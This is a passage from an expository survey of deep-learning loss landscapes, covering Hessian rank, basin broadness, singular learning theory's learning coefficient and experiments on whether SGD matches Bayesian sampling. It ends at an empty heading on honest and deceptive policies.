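Spencer Becker-Kahn, who worked through the calculations in comments under both posts, accepted most of the algebra but doubted that much followed from it. One of his objections was that a loss other than squared error puts its own Hessian between the two factors, so the matrix of inner products no longer appears by itself. Bushnaq answered that for the usual losses this only gives some outputs more weight than others, and Becker-Kahn later agreed that the point mattered less than he had thought.

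The need for a perfect fit is a more serious limitation. Consider a network with one weight that outputs Θ² whatever the input. If the label is −1, the loss is lowest at Θ = 0. The output's gradient is zero there, so GGᵀ is zero, but the curvature of the loss is 2, all of it from the term that a perfect fit would remove. Hebbar had stated that the Hessian and G have the same rank at any local minimum, but in the exchange he limited this claim to solutions with no error. Language models do not reach zero error on ordinary text, so the simple formula does not apply directly to their training loss.

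The same network shows that dependent gradients do not guarantee a large solution set. If the label is 0, the gradient at Θ = 0 is again zero and Hebbar's bound allows a one-dimensional solution set, but Θ = 0 is the only solution. Hebbar had acknowledged in a footnote that his bound works in one direction only. The submersion theorem, a standard result, fixes the dimension at exactly N − k when the gradients are independent and there are more weights than training outputs. It does not determine the dimension when the gradients are dependent, which is the case that the theory of broad basins is about.

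Becker-Kahn also questioned the use of the word "feature". In the cosine example, the derivatives are recognisable features because the output is linear in the weights. In a deep network, a derivative depends on all the other weights, and it need not be a feature in the sense used in interpretability research, where the word usually means something like a detector for a dog's head. Bushnaq replied that, for small changes to the weights, the derivatives describe what the network looks like when treated as a single linear layer. He called the inner product "a suggestive hint" rather than proof that he had the right notion of a feature. Becker-Kahn had a similar worry about "information loss". If it means that the network cannot distinguish certain inputs, that is already close to some derivatives vanishing, so saying that one causes the other explains little.

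His broadest criticism was that the calculations use nothing specific to neural networks. They hold for almost any smooth function, so he did not expect them to lead to a substantial conclusion about deep learning until someone included layers, activations, initialisation or gradient descent.

Hebbar replied that his non-trivial claim, about rectified networks, was in a video that accompanied the post. But he no longer believed that the claim's precise form was relevant to practical networks, and he thought the post as a whole had not held up well. He thought an approximate version could be saved by replacing low rank with something like a low determinant, though he doubted its value because he had since found better ways to frame the problem. The cosine example supports this change. The rank would be 3 whether the eigenvalue was 0.094 or 94, but the determinant would be much smaller with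 0.094.

### Flat directions in real architectures

*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) avoids the need for a perfect fit by replacing the training loss with a "behavioural loss", the average squared difference between a network's outputs and those of the trained network. This loss is zero at the trained weights, however poor the original fit, so the Hessian is again a matrix of inner products. It also excludes networks that reach the same training loss by making different mistakes.

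They then trace flat directions to structures inside the network:

- **Redundant activations.** If one neuron's activation is a fixed combination of the others' on all the training data, the network can shift weight between them. Each such dependence frees as many weights as the next layer has neurons, so 512 if the next layer has 512.
- **Redundant effects on the output.** Something similar happens if the output responds to fewer combinations of a layer's neurons than the layer has. The Hessian has a zero eigenvalue for each weight involved, but some of these directions are not truly free, because terms beyond the second order can still raise the loss.
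- **Synchronised neurons.** Rectified neurons that switch on for exactly the same inputs act together as a linear layer, so their weights can be mixed without changing the outputs. Ten neurons with ten different firing patterns have ten free directions, one rescaling each. If all ten share a pattern, and the weights feeding them are independent, they have a hundred.

Bushnaq and colleagues count a direction as free if moving along it changes the outputs by less than a chosen tolerance, because they do not expect exact dependence in a real network. They also argue that weight decay pushes weights that make no difference on the training data towards zero, so a network trained with it will tend to ignore kinds of variation absent from that data. This is a reason to expect broad solutions to generalise to new inputs, but it depends on weight decay as well as breadth.

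Because curvature is averaged over the data, a feature that serves one memorised example can be very sharp for that example and still be flat on average. Suppose that, across 1,000 inputs, moving a unit distance in one direction changes every output by 1, while moving the same distance in another changes one output by 10 and leaves the rest alone. The average curvatures are 1 and 0.1, even though the second direction has a curvature of 100 on the one input it affects.

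Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found this pattern in OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. They approximated the average curvature of the weights in three layers and removed the flattest directions. This cut the share of a set of memorised passages that the model could complete word for word from 99.9% to 3.4%. Its scores on logical reasoning were 95–106% of their original values, but its scores on mathematics fell to 66–74%, and it became somewhat worse at predicting text in general. In an image classifier trained with 10% random labels, the same edit cut the share of wrong labels the classifier reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5% and raised accuracy on new images from 67.0% to 71.7%.

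So a direction that is flat on average may still be in use. MacKay's count reflects this better than average curvature does, because it compares the prior precision with the total curvature over the data. In the example with 1,000 inputs, the total is 1,000 for the feature that serves every input and 100 for the direction that memorises one. With a prior precision of 1, these count as 0.999 and 0.990 of a parameter, so memorising one input adds nearly as much to the count as learning the shared feature.

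### The Jacobian without the basin

By 2024 some of the interest in basin broadness had faded. In *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* (2024), the pseudonymous LessWrong writer tailcalled split the Hessian into the same two terms and argued that the important part for generalisation is the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights (Hebbar's G with rows and columns exchanged). The derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs mostly measure how far the outputs are from the labels. Researchers were already studying J through the neural tangent kernel, a standard tool for modelling how networks learn and generalise.

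The empirical version of this kernel is JJᵀ. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, each entry measures how similarly two training inputs respond to a small change in the weights. Under the conditions of the 2022 derivation, the Hessian is JᵀJ, which has the same non-zero eigenvalues. The post by tailcalled is therefore consistent with the earlier result, but it makes going through the loss seem unnecessary. The gradient can also be computed on an input outside the training set. In the cosine example, the gradient at 0 shows that the flat direction changes the prediction there, which can't be seen from the Hessian on −1 and 1.

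The kernel has limits too. It depends on the training points, the current weights and the network's parameterisation, so rescaling the layers can change it, just as it changes the Hessian. According to the same post, part of a network can also saturate, passing on almost no gradient while still affecting the output.

Work on the kernel has nevertheless partly answered Becker-Kahn's question about features. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, examined small networks trained on modular addition (adding numbers as on a clock face). Researchers already knew that these networks use certain waves as features, and the kernel's leading eigenvectors lined up with those waves. In Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, the eigenvectors matched grammatical features such as parts of speech better than the principal components of the activations did. At least in these cases, the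 large eigenvalues correspond to features in the ordinary sense.

The small eigenvalues are harder to interpret. A commenter replied to tailcalled that losses such as w⁴ and w⁶ both have zero curvature at their minimum, although w⁶ has the broader basin, and that singular learning theory can be used to distinguish them.

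## What does singular learning theory correct?

The ellipsoid formula gives the basins of the losses w⁴ and w⁶ infinite width, but both widths are finite. If the loss must stay below t, the weight can range from −t^(1/4) to t^(1/4) for w⁴ and from −t^(1/6) to t^(1/6) for w⁶, which is wider when t is small. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory measures a minimum by how fast its basin shrinks as t falls, which makes curvature much less important.

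### Why a small constant does not repair the Hessian

The usual repair for a zero eigenvalue is to add a small constant to it. For the loss w⁴, adding 0.02 to the second derivative at the minimum makes the Laplace approximation the Gaussian for the loss 0.01w². The evidence depends on the integral of exp(−n × loss), which is about 1.81·n^(−1/4) for w⁴ and √(π/(0.01n)) for 0.01w².

| Examples n | Exact, w⁴ | Patched, 0.01w² |
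|---|---|---|
| 10² | 0.573 | 1.772 |
| 10⁴ | 0.181 | 0.177 |
| 10⁸ | 0.0181 | 0.00177 |

The patch nearly matches the exact value at 10⁴ examples, but is three times too large at 100 and ten times too small at 10⁸. A different constant would only change the number of examples at which they match, because the two integrals shrink at different rates.

Hebbar's constant comes partly from the prior, which does not grow with the data, so the estimated width of the w⁴ basin never shrinks, however many examples there are. This is correct for a perfectly flat direction, which the data do not constrain, but wrong for w⁴.

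The Laplace approximation fails for a different reason where lines of minima cross. If the earlier network that multiplies its input by a and then by b is trained to output zero, its loss is ½a²b². The loss is zero whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the minima form two lines that cross at the origin. At (1, 0), the curvature is 1 across the line and 0 along it. At the origin, every second derivative is zero, yet moving diagonally raises the loss. A Gaussian cannot have the shape of a cross, so the approximation cannot fit there, whatever constant is chosen.

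In *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020), Murfet, Wei and colleagues tried the Laplace approximation on the last layers of small networks. Its prediction errors were at least ten times those of the other approximations they tested.

### The learning coefficient

Let V(t) be the volume of weights near a minimum whose loss is within t of the lowest value. Watanabe's theory shows that, as t shrinks,

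V(t) ≈ c · t^λ · (log 1/t)^(m−1)

for some constant c. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, also known as the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), and the whole number m is its multiplicity. A smaller λ means that more volume remains at a tight tolerance. In simple cases one can find both numbers by measuring the region directly, here with each weight between −1 and 1:

| Loss | Region where the loss is below t | λ | m |
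|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | disc of area πt | 1 | 1 |
| w₁², with w₂ free | strip of area 4√t | 1/2 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂² | cross of area 4√t · (1 + ½ log 1/t) | 1/2 | 2 |
| w^(2k) | interval of length 2t^(1/(2k)) | 1/(2k) | 1 |

The strip and the cross have the same λ, but the extra logarithm makes the cross larger. At t = 10⁻⁴ it has 5.6 times the area of the strip, and at t = 10⁻⁸ about ten times.

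For harder cases, Watanabe uses the integral of the excess loss raised to a power z. For w^(2k) between −1 and 1, this integral is 2/(2kz + 1), which blows up at z = −1/(2k). In general, the largest z at which the integral blows up is −λ, and m is the order of the blow-up there. For w₁²w₂², the integral is the square of 2/(2z + 1), so the blow-up at −1/2 has order 2 and m is 2. The method works for any analytic loss because, as Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964, there are coordinates in which such a loss looks locally like a product of powers. Networks of rectified linear units are not analytic, so they need extra care.

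If the loss near a minimum is a sum of r squares and the other directions are flat, λ is r/2. Murfet and colleagues therefore treat 2λ as the number of effective parameters. In such a valley this agrees with MacKay's count, γ, which approaches r as the amount of data grows. For a loss of w⁴, MacKay's count is zero because the curvature at the minimum is zero, but 2λ is one half.

### The corrected free energy

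The volume law leads almost directly to the free energy. With n examples, weights whose average loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n have very little posterior probability. The evidence is therefore roughly the best likelihood times V(1/n), and taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's formula:

−log p(D) ≈ nL(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + terms that stay bounded

Here w₀ is a best setting of the weights. In a regular model λ = d/2 and m = 1, which gives the Bayesian information criterion. For the two-weight network and a million examples, the penalty under that criterion is 13.8 nats for any target. Under Watanabe's formula, it is 6.9 nats if the target is ab = 1, where the minima form smooth curves, and about 4.3 nats if the target is ab = 0, where the curves cross. The penalty therefore depends on the target as well as the network's architecture.

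The formula also describes a competition between regions of weight space. In Filan's 2024 interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet gave the example of a loss that looks like a sum of ten squares near its lowest minimum and a sum of eight squares near a slightly higher one. Their learning coefficients are 5 and 4. Suppose the loss at the higher minimum is greater by 0.01 nats per example. With 100 examples, its total loss is 1 nat higher but its penalty is log 100 = 4.6 nats lower, so the posterior favours it by about 37 to 1. With 10,000 examples, its total loss is 100 nats higher and its penalty only 9.2 nats lower, so the posterior overwhelmingly favours the lower minimum. The preference switches at around 650 examples. Researchers call such a switch a phase transition.

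λ also determines how well a Bayesian predicts new data. If the model can represent the true distribution, the expected error is about λ/n for someone who averages predictions over the whole posterior. Murfet and colleagues point out that a single best-fitting set of weights generally does worse in a singular model, with an error of C/n for some C larger than λ. An ordinary trained network is a single set of weights, so the λ/n result does not directly cover it.

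Jesse Hoogland brought these ideas to LessWrong in 2023. He argued that loss basins are really valleys, and warned readers against adding a small constant to make a Hessian invertible, because the zero eigenvalues are informative. He also distinguished symmetries that are always present, such as the rescaling of rectified neurons, from those that depend on the weights. For example, if a neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value. Training can create or break this second kind of symmetry, so the effective number of parameters can change as a network learns.

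Hoogland summed up the theory by equating complex singularities with fewer parameters, simpler functions and better generalisation. Watanabe's theorems connect singularities with effective parameters and with Bayesian generalisation, but they do not settle whether a low λ means a simple function. A commenter also objected to Hoogland's attack on classical learning theory. One of its main measures, the VC dimension, depends only on which functions a model can represent, so redundant weights do not inflate it. Hoogland agreed that his complaint about counting parameters really applied to the Bayesian information criterion.

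### A case with an exact answer

*Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models* (Rao, 2026) measured the error of the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) in linear models simple enough for the evidence to have an exact formula. The models have d parameters, but the data depend on only r combinations of them. The learning coefficient is therefore r/2, so BIC's penalty of (d/2) log n is too large by ((d − r)/2) log n.

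With six parameters and rank 1, the theory predicts that the estimated log evidence falls below the exact value by a further 2.5 nats for each unit increase in log n, and Rao measured 2.50. At rank 3 the prediction was 1.5 and the measurement 1.49. At rank 6, where the model is regular, the error hardly changed with n. With r/2 in place of d/2, the error changed by between 0.01 and 0.07 nats per unit of log n at every rank.

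Rao also described the same three-dimensional subspace in two ways, once with three vectors and once with six. The exact log evidence was almost the same for both, at −297.53 and −297.76, but the Bayesian information criterion gave −293.80 and −301.75, a difference of about eight nats.

These models have flat valleys but no crossings. Their posterior is exactly Gaussian, so a Laplace approximation that kept the prior in the Hessian would give the exact evidence. The experiment therefore shows the error in counting every parameter, but it does not test the harder cases that require Watanabe's theory.

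### Estimating λ by sampling

λ is rarely known exactly. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that works for any polynomial in two variables with rational coefficients, but a language model has billions of weights. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) instead estimate the value of λ near one trained set of weights. They call this value the local learning coefficient (LLC).

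The method relies on a fact about random sampling. Draw values of w with probability proportional to exp(−s·w²), and the average of s·w² is ½ for every s. Do the same with w⁴ and the average of s·w⁴ is ¼. In both cases the answer is λ, so one can estimate λ by letting the weights wander around the minimum and measuring how much the loss rises on average. For a network with trained weights w*, the estimate is

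λ̂ = nβ · (average of L(w) over the samples − L(w*)), with β = 1/log n

The samples come from a variant of SGD that adds random noise to each step and pulls the weights slightly back towards w* to keep them nearby.

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in turn. These are among the few networks with a known λ, and the estimates were accurate for models of up to 100 million parameters. They then trained an image classifier, ResNet18, on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave a lower LLC and better test accuracy, even when the training loss had reached zero. No one knows the true λ of this classifier, so its estimates are mainly useful for comparing training runs. The sampling can also be slow because, Scherlis and Belrose say, it takes many passes through the data. They offer their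 own estimate of local volume as an alternative that needs less computation.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, checked LLC estimates against compressibility, which is easier to measure. They proved that some code can describe both a model and its data with an overhead of about λ log n, which extends Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's description-length argument to singular models. They then used a rougher argument to predict that a network with a larger λ needs more bits per weight to keep its loss within a given tolerance.

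They tested this on models with up to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. At many points in training, they rounded the weights to a limited number of levels and looked for the fewest levels that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Over a large part of training, this number rose linearly with the estimated LLC, with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit) for the models in their main figure.

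This is good evidence that the estimates track something real in large models, but weaker evidence for the formula. Both quantities rose during training, so some correlation was likely anyway. The fits also leave out part of training. A loss increase of 0.5 is also large, since it cuts the geometric mean probability that the model gives to the correct next token by about 40%. At that tolerance, the leading term of the formula allows at most half a bit per weight, so the neglected terms must account for most of the bits. Urdshals and colleagues warn that the estimates are sensitive to the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true λ.

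### How much data does the limit need?

Watanabe's formula becomes exact as n grows, but it gives no estimate of how large n must be. Suppose the true loss is w⁴ + 0.01w². The quadratic term dominates close to the minimum, so the theoretical λ is ½. But sampling w with probability proportional to exp(−n × loss) gives an estimate of about 0.27 at n = 100, and the estimate reaches 0.50 only when n is far above 10⁴. With little data, the model behaves as if it were singular, even though it is not.

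Dmitry Vaintrob made this objection more generally in the LessWrong post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. He argued that exact singularities are fragile, because a tiny change to the loss can remove them, and that the error at finite n can be enormous in models with many weights. One of his examples is factorising a weight matrix into two smaller ones. Rao's models have an exact rank, but the singular values of real weight matrices tend to fall off gradually, with no clear gap between those that matter and those that are nearly zero. According to Vaintrob, treating the small singular values as exactly zero gives the wrong growth of the free energy with n.

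Vaintrob's later post, *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* (online by June 2026), works through a case that should suit the theory. A network with one input, 128 tanh neurons and one output has to learn the zero function. Vaintrob writes the network's output as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a standard series of increasingly wiggly curves. The loss is then the sum of their squared coefficients. These coefficients shrink so fast that only the first few terms make a detectable difference with n examples. The number of detectable terms grows roughly as the square of log n, and it limits the measured λ̂. His sampling experiment agrees with this slow growth, though he cautions that such measurements are unreliable at low loss. He puts the theoretical λ at 64 and concludes that λ̂ would reach it only with more data than the visible universe could hold.

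The figure of 64 was much too high. Benjamin Gerraty, a doctoral student at the University of Melbourne, pointed this out in a comment, and Vaintrob accepted the correction, adding that Watanabe had emailed him about the same mistake. *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (Watanabe, 2026) gives the exact formula for this kind of network, which comes to 5.65 for 128 neurons.

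Vaintrob replied that the basic problem remained, because the free energy still stays low until n is very large. The correction does lower the threshold a great deal. If λ̂ grows as the square of log n, reaching 5.65 instead of 64 takes a log n about 3.4 times smaller, so a threshold of 10⁸⁰ examples would fall to about 10²⁴, which is still far more than any training set contains. Gerraty answered that the argument needs λ to grow with the width of the network. In some two-layer linear networks λ is independent of the width, so widening them need not raise the amount of data required.

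Watanabe's paper also shows that λ is 64 if the input weights stay frozen at random values and only the 128 output weights learn, because the model is then regular and λ is half the number of trainable weights. Training all 256 weights lowers λ to 5.65, so the model with twice as many trainable weights has less than a tenth of the effective parameters. But the finite-data problem affects the frozen model too, so slow convergence is not limited to singular models. Before Watanabe takes the limit, the main term of the frozen model's error contains a sum of nν/(nν + 1) over the eigenvalues ν, which is MacKay's effective number of parameters. The 128 tanh curves are close to combinations of a few simple polynomials, so most of the eigenvalues are tiny and contribute almost nothing at realistic n.

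Vaintrob accepts that the LLC estimator measures the size of a basin at a given tolerance, and that this size matters for Bayesian generalisation. But he objects to treating the result as the λ of a singularity. He thinks this is justified only for very symmetric tasks on linear or shallow quadratic networks, and for models with around 20 parameters.

Murfet gave a general answer to such objections in a LessWrong discussion in spring 2026. He argued that scientists often use expansions that are exact only in a limit, and that they have to run experiments at realistic n because they cannot determine from theory alone when the neglected terms are small enough. His opponent replied that one can also work out particular cases on paper, as Vaintrob had done. The experiments so far do not settle the disagreement. Lau and colleagues' results for deep linear networks agree with the theory, but these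 networks belong to a class that Vaintrob largely exempts from his criticism. For large language models, nobody has a theoretical λ to compare with the estimates.

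## Are large regions simple, and does SGD find them?

Watanabe's theory identifies the regions of weight space that dominate a Bayesian posterior. The argument from basin volume holds only if the functions in those regions are also simple and SGD ends up in the same regions. Both conditions depend on facts about neural networks that are not part of the theory.

### A machine that prefers x⁴ to 1

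Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argued on LessWrong that a low λ need not mean a simple function. It depends on the parameter-function map, which takes each setting of the weights to the function that the network then computes. His example is a machine with 15 weights that computes polynomials:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

The only training example is the point (1, 1). The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit it, and most people would call the constant the simplest. According to Skalse, x⁴ has the lowest λ, because more directions in weight space leave it unchanged.

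A calculation does not support this. If the loss covers only the point (1, 1), λ is ½ at every solution, because changing θ₁ always changes f(1) at the same rate. To compare the five functions, the loss has to cover at least five different inputs, enough to distinguish any two of these polynomials. It then behaves like the sum of the squared errors in the five coefficients. No two coefficients share a weight, so their contributions to λ add up. A coefficient that should be 1 contributes ½, and so does one that should be zero, however many weights are multiplied to form it, just as w₁²w₂² has the same λ as w₁². The total is therefore 5/2 for every function, and only the multiplicity m differs. It starts at 1 and rises by k − 1 for each product of k weights that should be zero.

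| Function | Weights in its coefficient | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| x⁴ | 1 | 5/2 | 11 |
| x³ | 2 | 5/2 | 10 |
| x² | 3 | 5/2 | 9 |
| x | 4 | 5/2 | 8 |
| 1 | 5 | 5/2 | 7 |

The example therefore fails as stated, though the machine does lean the way Skalse said. A higher multiplicity means more volume, so x⁴ has an advantage over the constant of 4 log log n in the free energy. That is about 10 nats at a million examples, although the bounded terms can take back a good part of it, and squaring the number of examples adds only 2.8 nats. (His first version had the weights in the opposite order, which would have favoured the constant. He swapped them after a reader objected.)

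A smaller model is a better example of his point. Let f(x) = a³ + bx, with weights a and b. The functions 1 and x both fit the data point (1, 1). Near the constant function, where a = 1 and b = 0, λ is ½ + ½ = 1. Near x, where a = 0 and b = 1, the loss behaves like a⁶ + (b − 1)², so λ is 1/6 + ½ = 2/3. With a million examples, the penalty for x is 4.6 nats lower, which makes its evidence about a hundred times higher, other things being equal. Watanabe's theorems don't rule out such a model.

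Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected to the claim that the theory abstracts away from the parameter-function map. He argued that the polynomial machine has its odd preferences because λ depends on the map. He is right, but the criticism still holds. Although one can calculate λ for any given map, the theorems apply to good and bad maps alike, so they cannot explain why neural networks have good maps.

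Daniel Murfet, one of the theory's main advocates, granted the general point in the comments under Skalse's post. He distinguished λ from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. Kolmogorov complexity depends only on the function, up to a constant that depends on the programming language. λ measures the information needed to refine weights that are already almost right, and that amount depends on the model. Murfet thought the two were related, but he agreed that someone could build a machine in which they diverge.

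He also split the puzzle of generalisation in two. One question is how a model with far more weights than data can generalise at all, when the Bayesian information criterion suggests that it should not. Murfet thought the theory came close to settling this, apart from doubts about finite data and about the difference between SGD and Bayesian learning. The other question is why neural networks, out of all such models, do in fact generalise on the data that people care about. He said the theory was far from answering that. It does make the question more specific. For a single set of weights drawn from the posterior, the expected loss on new data is about

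L₀ + (λ + ν)/n

where L₀ is roughly the lowest loss the model can reach and ν, the singular fluctuation, measures how much the fit varies across the posterior. So one has to explain why all three are small for neural networks on natural data. Skalse called Murfet's account of the second question exactly his own criticism. In the LessWrong discussion of spring 2026, Murfet still held that the theory does not explain why SGD generalises in such large models. He did expect that comparing the Bayesian probabilities of regions would turn out to predict a good deal about where SGD goes.

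### Why large regions are usually simple anyway

A commenter under Skalse's post gave a general reason to expect large regions to hold simple functions, and it applies to far more than neural networks. At most 1,000 functions can each occupy at least a thousandth of weight space. If we know the map from weights to functions, we can list the functions in order of size and pick out any of those 1,000 with ten bits. A function with a share P of the prior can therefore be described in about log₂(1/P) bits, plus the bits needed to describe the map. If the map has a short description, no complex function can have a large share.

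The polynomial machine is consistent with this rule. It can favor x⁴ over 1 because both functions have very short descriptions, and the rule only constrains differences larger than the length of the machine's description.

The bound works in only one direction, since a simple function can still have a tiny share. Polynomial fitting satisfies the bound but often generalises badly. The bound therefore doesn't explain why neural networks give large shares to so many of the simple functions that turn out to be useful. Another commenter sketched a partial answer. Suppose that a network with three neurons generates the data and a network with four neurons has to learn them. Two of the four neurons can share the work of one in any proportion, so the solutions form a continuous family and λ falls. There is no such freedom if the target needs all four neurons. This shows that networks favour functions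 that smaller networks can compute, which explains generalisation if the world tends to produce such functions. Skalse called his own polynomial example pathological and thought that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks.

Experiments support that. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2021), which Skalse co-wrote, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues studied networks that label handwritten digits as odd or even. They trained the networks on 10,000 images and defined a function by the labels it gives to 100 test images, so there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions. They estimated the probability that random weights that fit the training images compute a given function. Functions with more test errors had exponentially lower probabilities. They also tended to be more complex, meaning that more test images lay close to an image that the network would label differently.

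The bias has to be enormous to have any effect. Only about one in 10²⁵ possible labellings has three or fewer errors, yet nearly all the probability is on labellings that are roughly that accurate.

### How closely SGD matches random sampling

Mingard and colleagues then asked whether SGD reaches each function about as often as random sampling would. They trained the network a million times from different starting weights, stopping each run when it first labelled every training image correctly, and counted how often each labelling of the test images came up. Drawing random weights until they fit 10,000 images would take far too long, so for the Bayesian side of the comparison they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, which describes the functions that infinitely wide random networks compute.

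SGD and Bayesian sampling found 913 functions in common. These accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples, and a few tens of functions made up 90% of each. A function's probabilities under the two methods usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The match was similar, though sometimes looser, for other optimisers, convolutional networks and a network that classified film reviews.

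Some agreement was inevitable because both methods made few errors. SGD got 1.88% of the test labels wrong on average and the Gaussian process 1.61%, so if the same few ambiguous digits cause most of the errors, the same labellings will keep appearing. But low error does not guarantee a close match. Mingard and colleagues also sampled from the neural tangent kernel, which here idealises gradient descent as training an infinitely wide network in infinitely small steps. Its average error was 1.69%, between the other two, yet only 65.8% of the SGD runs produced a function that it also found. The main weakness is that the Gaussian process stands in for the posterior of the actual network, which has a finite width. Mingard and colleagues concluded that SGD is not the primary source of the bias towards simple functions, but that it has smaller effects, which depend on settings such as the batch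 size.

Later experiments with finite networks gave conflicting results. As Pakman and colleagues recount, Peleg and Hein drew random weights until a network fitted up to 32 training examples, and these networks generalised worse than trained ones. Yang and colleagues used more data and a simulation method from physics, and often found that typical low-loss networks generalised as well as trained ones or better. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference. They tested this on three small convolutional networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights each, where every weight was either +1 or −1.

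Their method, the Wang–Landau algorithm, moves through weight space by flipping a few weights at a time. It steers away from combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. The strength of the steering needed to visit all combinations equally often gives the number of weight settings at each one. These counts show the most common test accuracy among all networks that fit every training image, which random sampling would almost always produce. The table shows how many percentage points higher than this the test accuracy was after training on small batches.

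| Images and network | 30 training images | 300 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, base | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| Digits, deeper | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| Digits, wider | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Clothing, base | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Clothing, deeper | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Clothing, wider | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

The advantage of training falls sharply between 30 and 300 images in every row. Between 300 and 600 images, it falls in three rows and rises in the other three, but those rises are small compared with the variation between runs.

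Part of the fall is also arithmetic, since two accuracies that both approach 100% must get closer. The ratio of the error rates did not always fall. On the digits, the base network's error under random sampling was 1.7 times its error under full-batch gradient descent with 30 images, 2.0 times with 300 and 2.2 times with 600, so the relative gap grew even as the gap in percentage points shrank. On the clothing images, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

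Full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training images at every step, did better on average than small batches in 16 of the 18 comparisons, so any advantage training has here does not come from the randomness of the batches. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias matters most when data are scarce and that volume matters more as data accumulate. This fits the result of Mingard and colleagues, who used 10,000 images and found that SGD matched the posterior more closely as they went from 1,000 to 20,000. However, networks with two-valued weights trained on 600 images differ greatly from those normally used.

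### A theory of where SGD settles

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, try to derive the match instead of measuring it. Late in training, the weights usually drift more slowly than they would in an ordinary random walk. Hennick and De Baerdemacker model this as diffusion through a porous material, in which λ describes the shape of the pores. If the drift reaches a steady state, the probability of finding the weights at w is, in suitable units,

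p(w) ∝ exp(−L(w)/D)

where D measures how freely the weights diffuse in that region. With a flat prior, the Bayesian posterior is proportional to exp(−nL(w)). SGD's distribution is therefore the posterior raised to the power 1/(nD), which statisticians call a tempered posterior. Tempering changes how strongly the distribution prefers low loss. Two settings of the weights with the same loss in the same region remain equally likely, so larger sets of good weights still get more probability.

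The derivation assumes large batches, a steady state, and a constant λ across the region. It does not cover adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which most practitioners use for language models. The assumption of constant λ matters most for the argument from basin volume, which compares basins whose λ may differ.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker compared regions by training many copies of a small network on a toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points. They grouped the solutions into clusters and compared each cluster's share of the solutions with its share of an approximate posterior. SGD favoured one cluster more than the posterior did. After they corrected for tempering, the two distributions were almost identical, with a divergence of 0.009 nats. However, they chose the correction's length scale by checking which value made theory and experiment agree, so a close fit on a handful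 of clusters is weak evidence.

Scherlis and Belrose give a reason to doubt that SGD is Bayesian inside a single basin. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent narrows the distribution of weights much faster along steep directions than along shallow ones. Noise of equal strength in all directions could correct this, but SGD's noise is stronger in the steep ones. Hennick and De Baerdemacker avoid this problem by arguing that a single number, D, describes the diffusion well enough over long runs. Scherlis and Belrose prefer a weaker claim, that the chance of ending up in a basin is proportional to its volume under the initial distribution, regardless of how the weights move inside it. Testing that directly would require measuring the set of starting weights that lead to each outcome, which they leave to future work.

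### Measuring the region around one network

Scherlis and Belrose measured the "local volume" of a trained network. This is the probability that weights drawn from the initial distribution land in a region around the trained weights where the network's predictions barely change. They usually allow an average divergence of 0.01 nats. Like Fan and colleagues, they count only the points that a straight line from the trained weights can reach without leaving the region.

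Sampling directions uniformly at random hugely underestimates the volume. To reduce this error, the estimator samples flatter directions more often and corrects for the bias afterwards. The Adam optimiser already keeps a running average of squared gradients for each weight, which roughly indicates which directions are flat. Because the estimator is still right on average, the chance that it overestimates the volume by a factor of a thousand or more is at most one in a thousand. A higher estimate is therefore almost certainly closer to the true volume, but nobody knows how far below it even the best estimate falls.

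For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, the estimate is one in 10^360,000,000. That is about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits needed to store each weight at ordinary precision. Either the estimate is still much too low, or the initial distribution is a poor guide to where trained weights lie.

Scherlis and Belrose also trained two versions of an image classifier with 3.4 million weights, one normally and one with an extra loss term that rewarded wrong answers on a separate "poison" set of images. They call the second network poisoned. Both networks fitted the ordinary training data, but the poisoned one did worse on new images and ended with a smaller local volume. Its volume was larger than the normal network's for much of training, then fell below it at around 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network's performance on new images also diverged from its performance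 on the poison set. The volumes differed even when the researchers measured them on clean training images, where the two networks behaved alike.

This is expected if functions that generalise badly take more information to specify. But the poisoned network had an additional task to learn, so we would expect it to need more information anyway. And because the extra term pushed SGD into the smaller region, the experiment doesn't show whether SGD would avoid that region without the term.

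### Honest and deceptive policies

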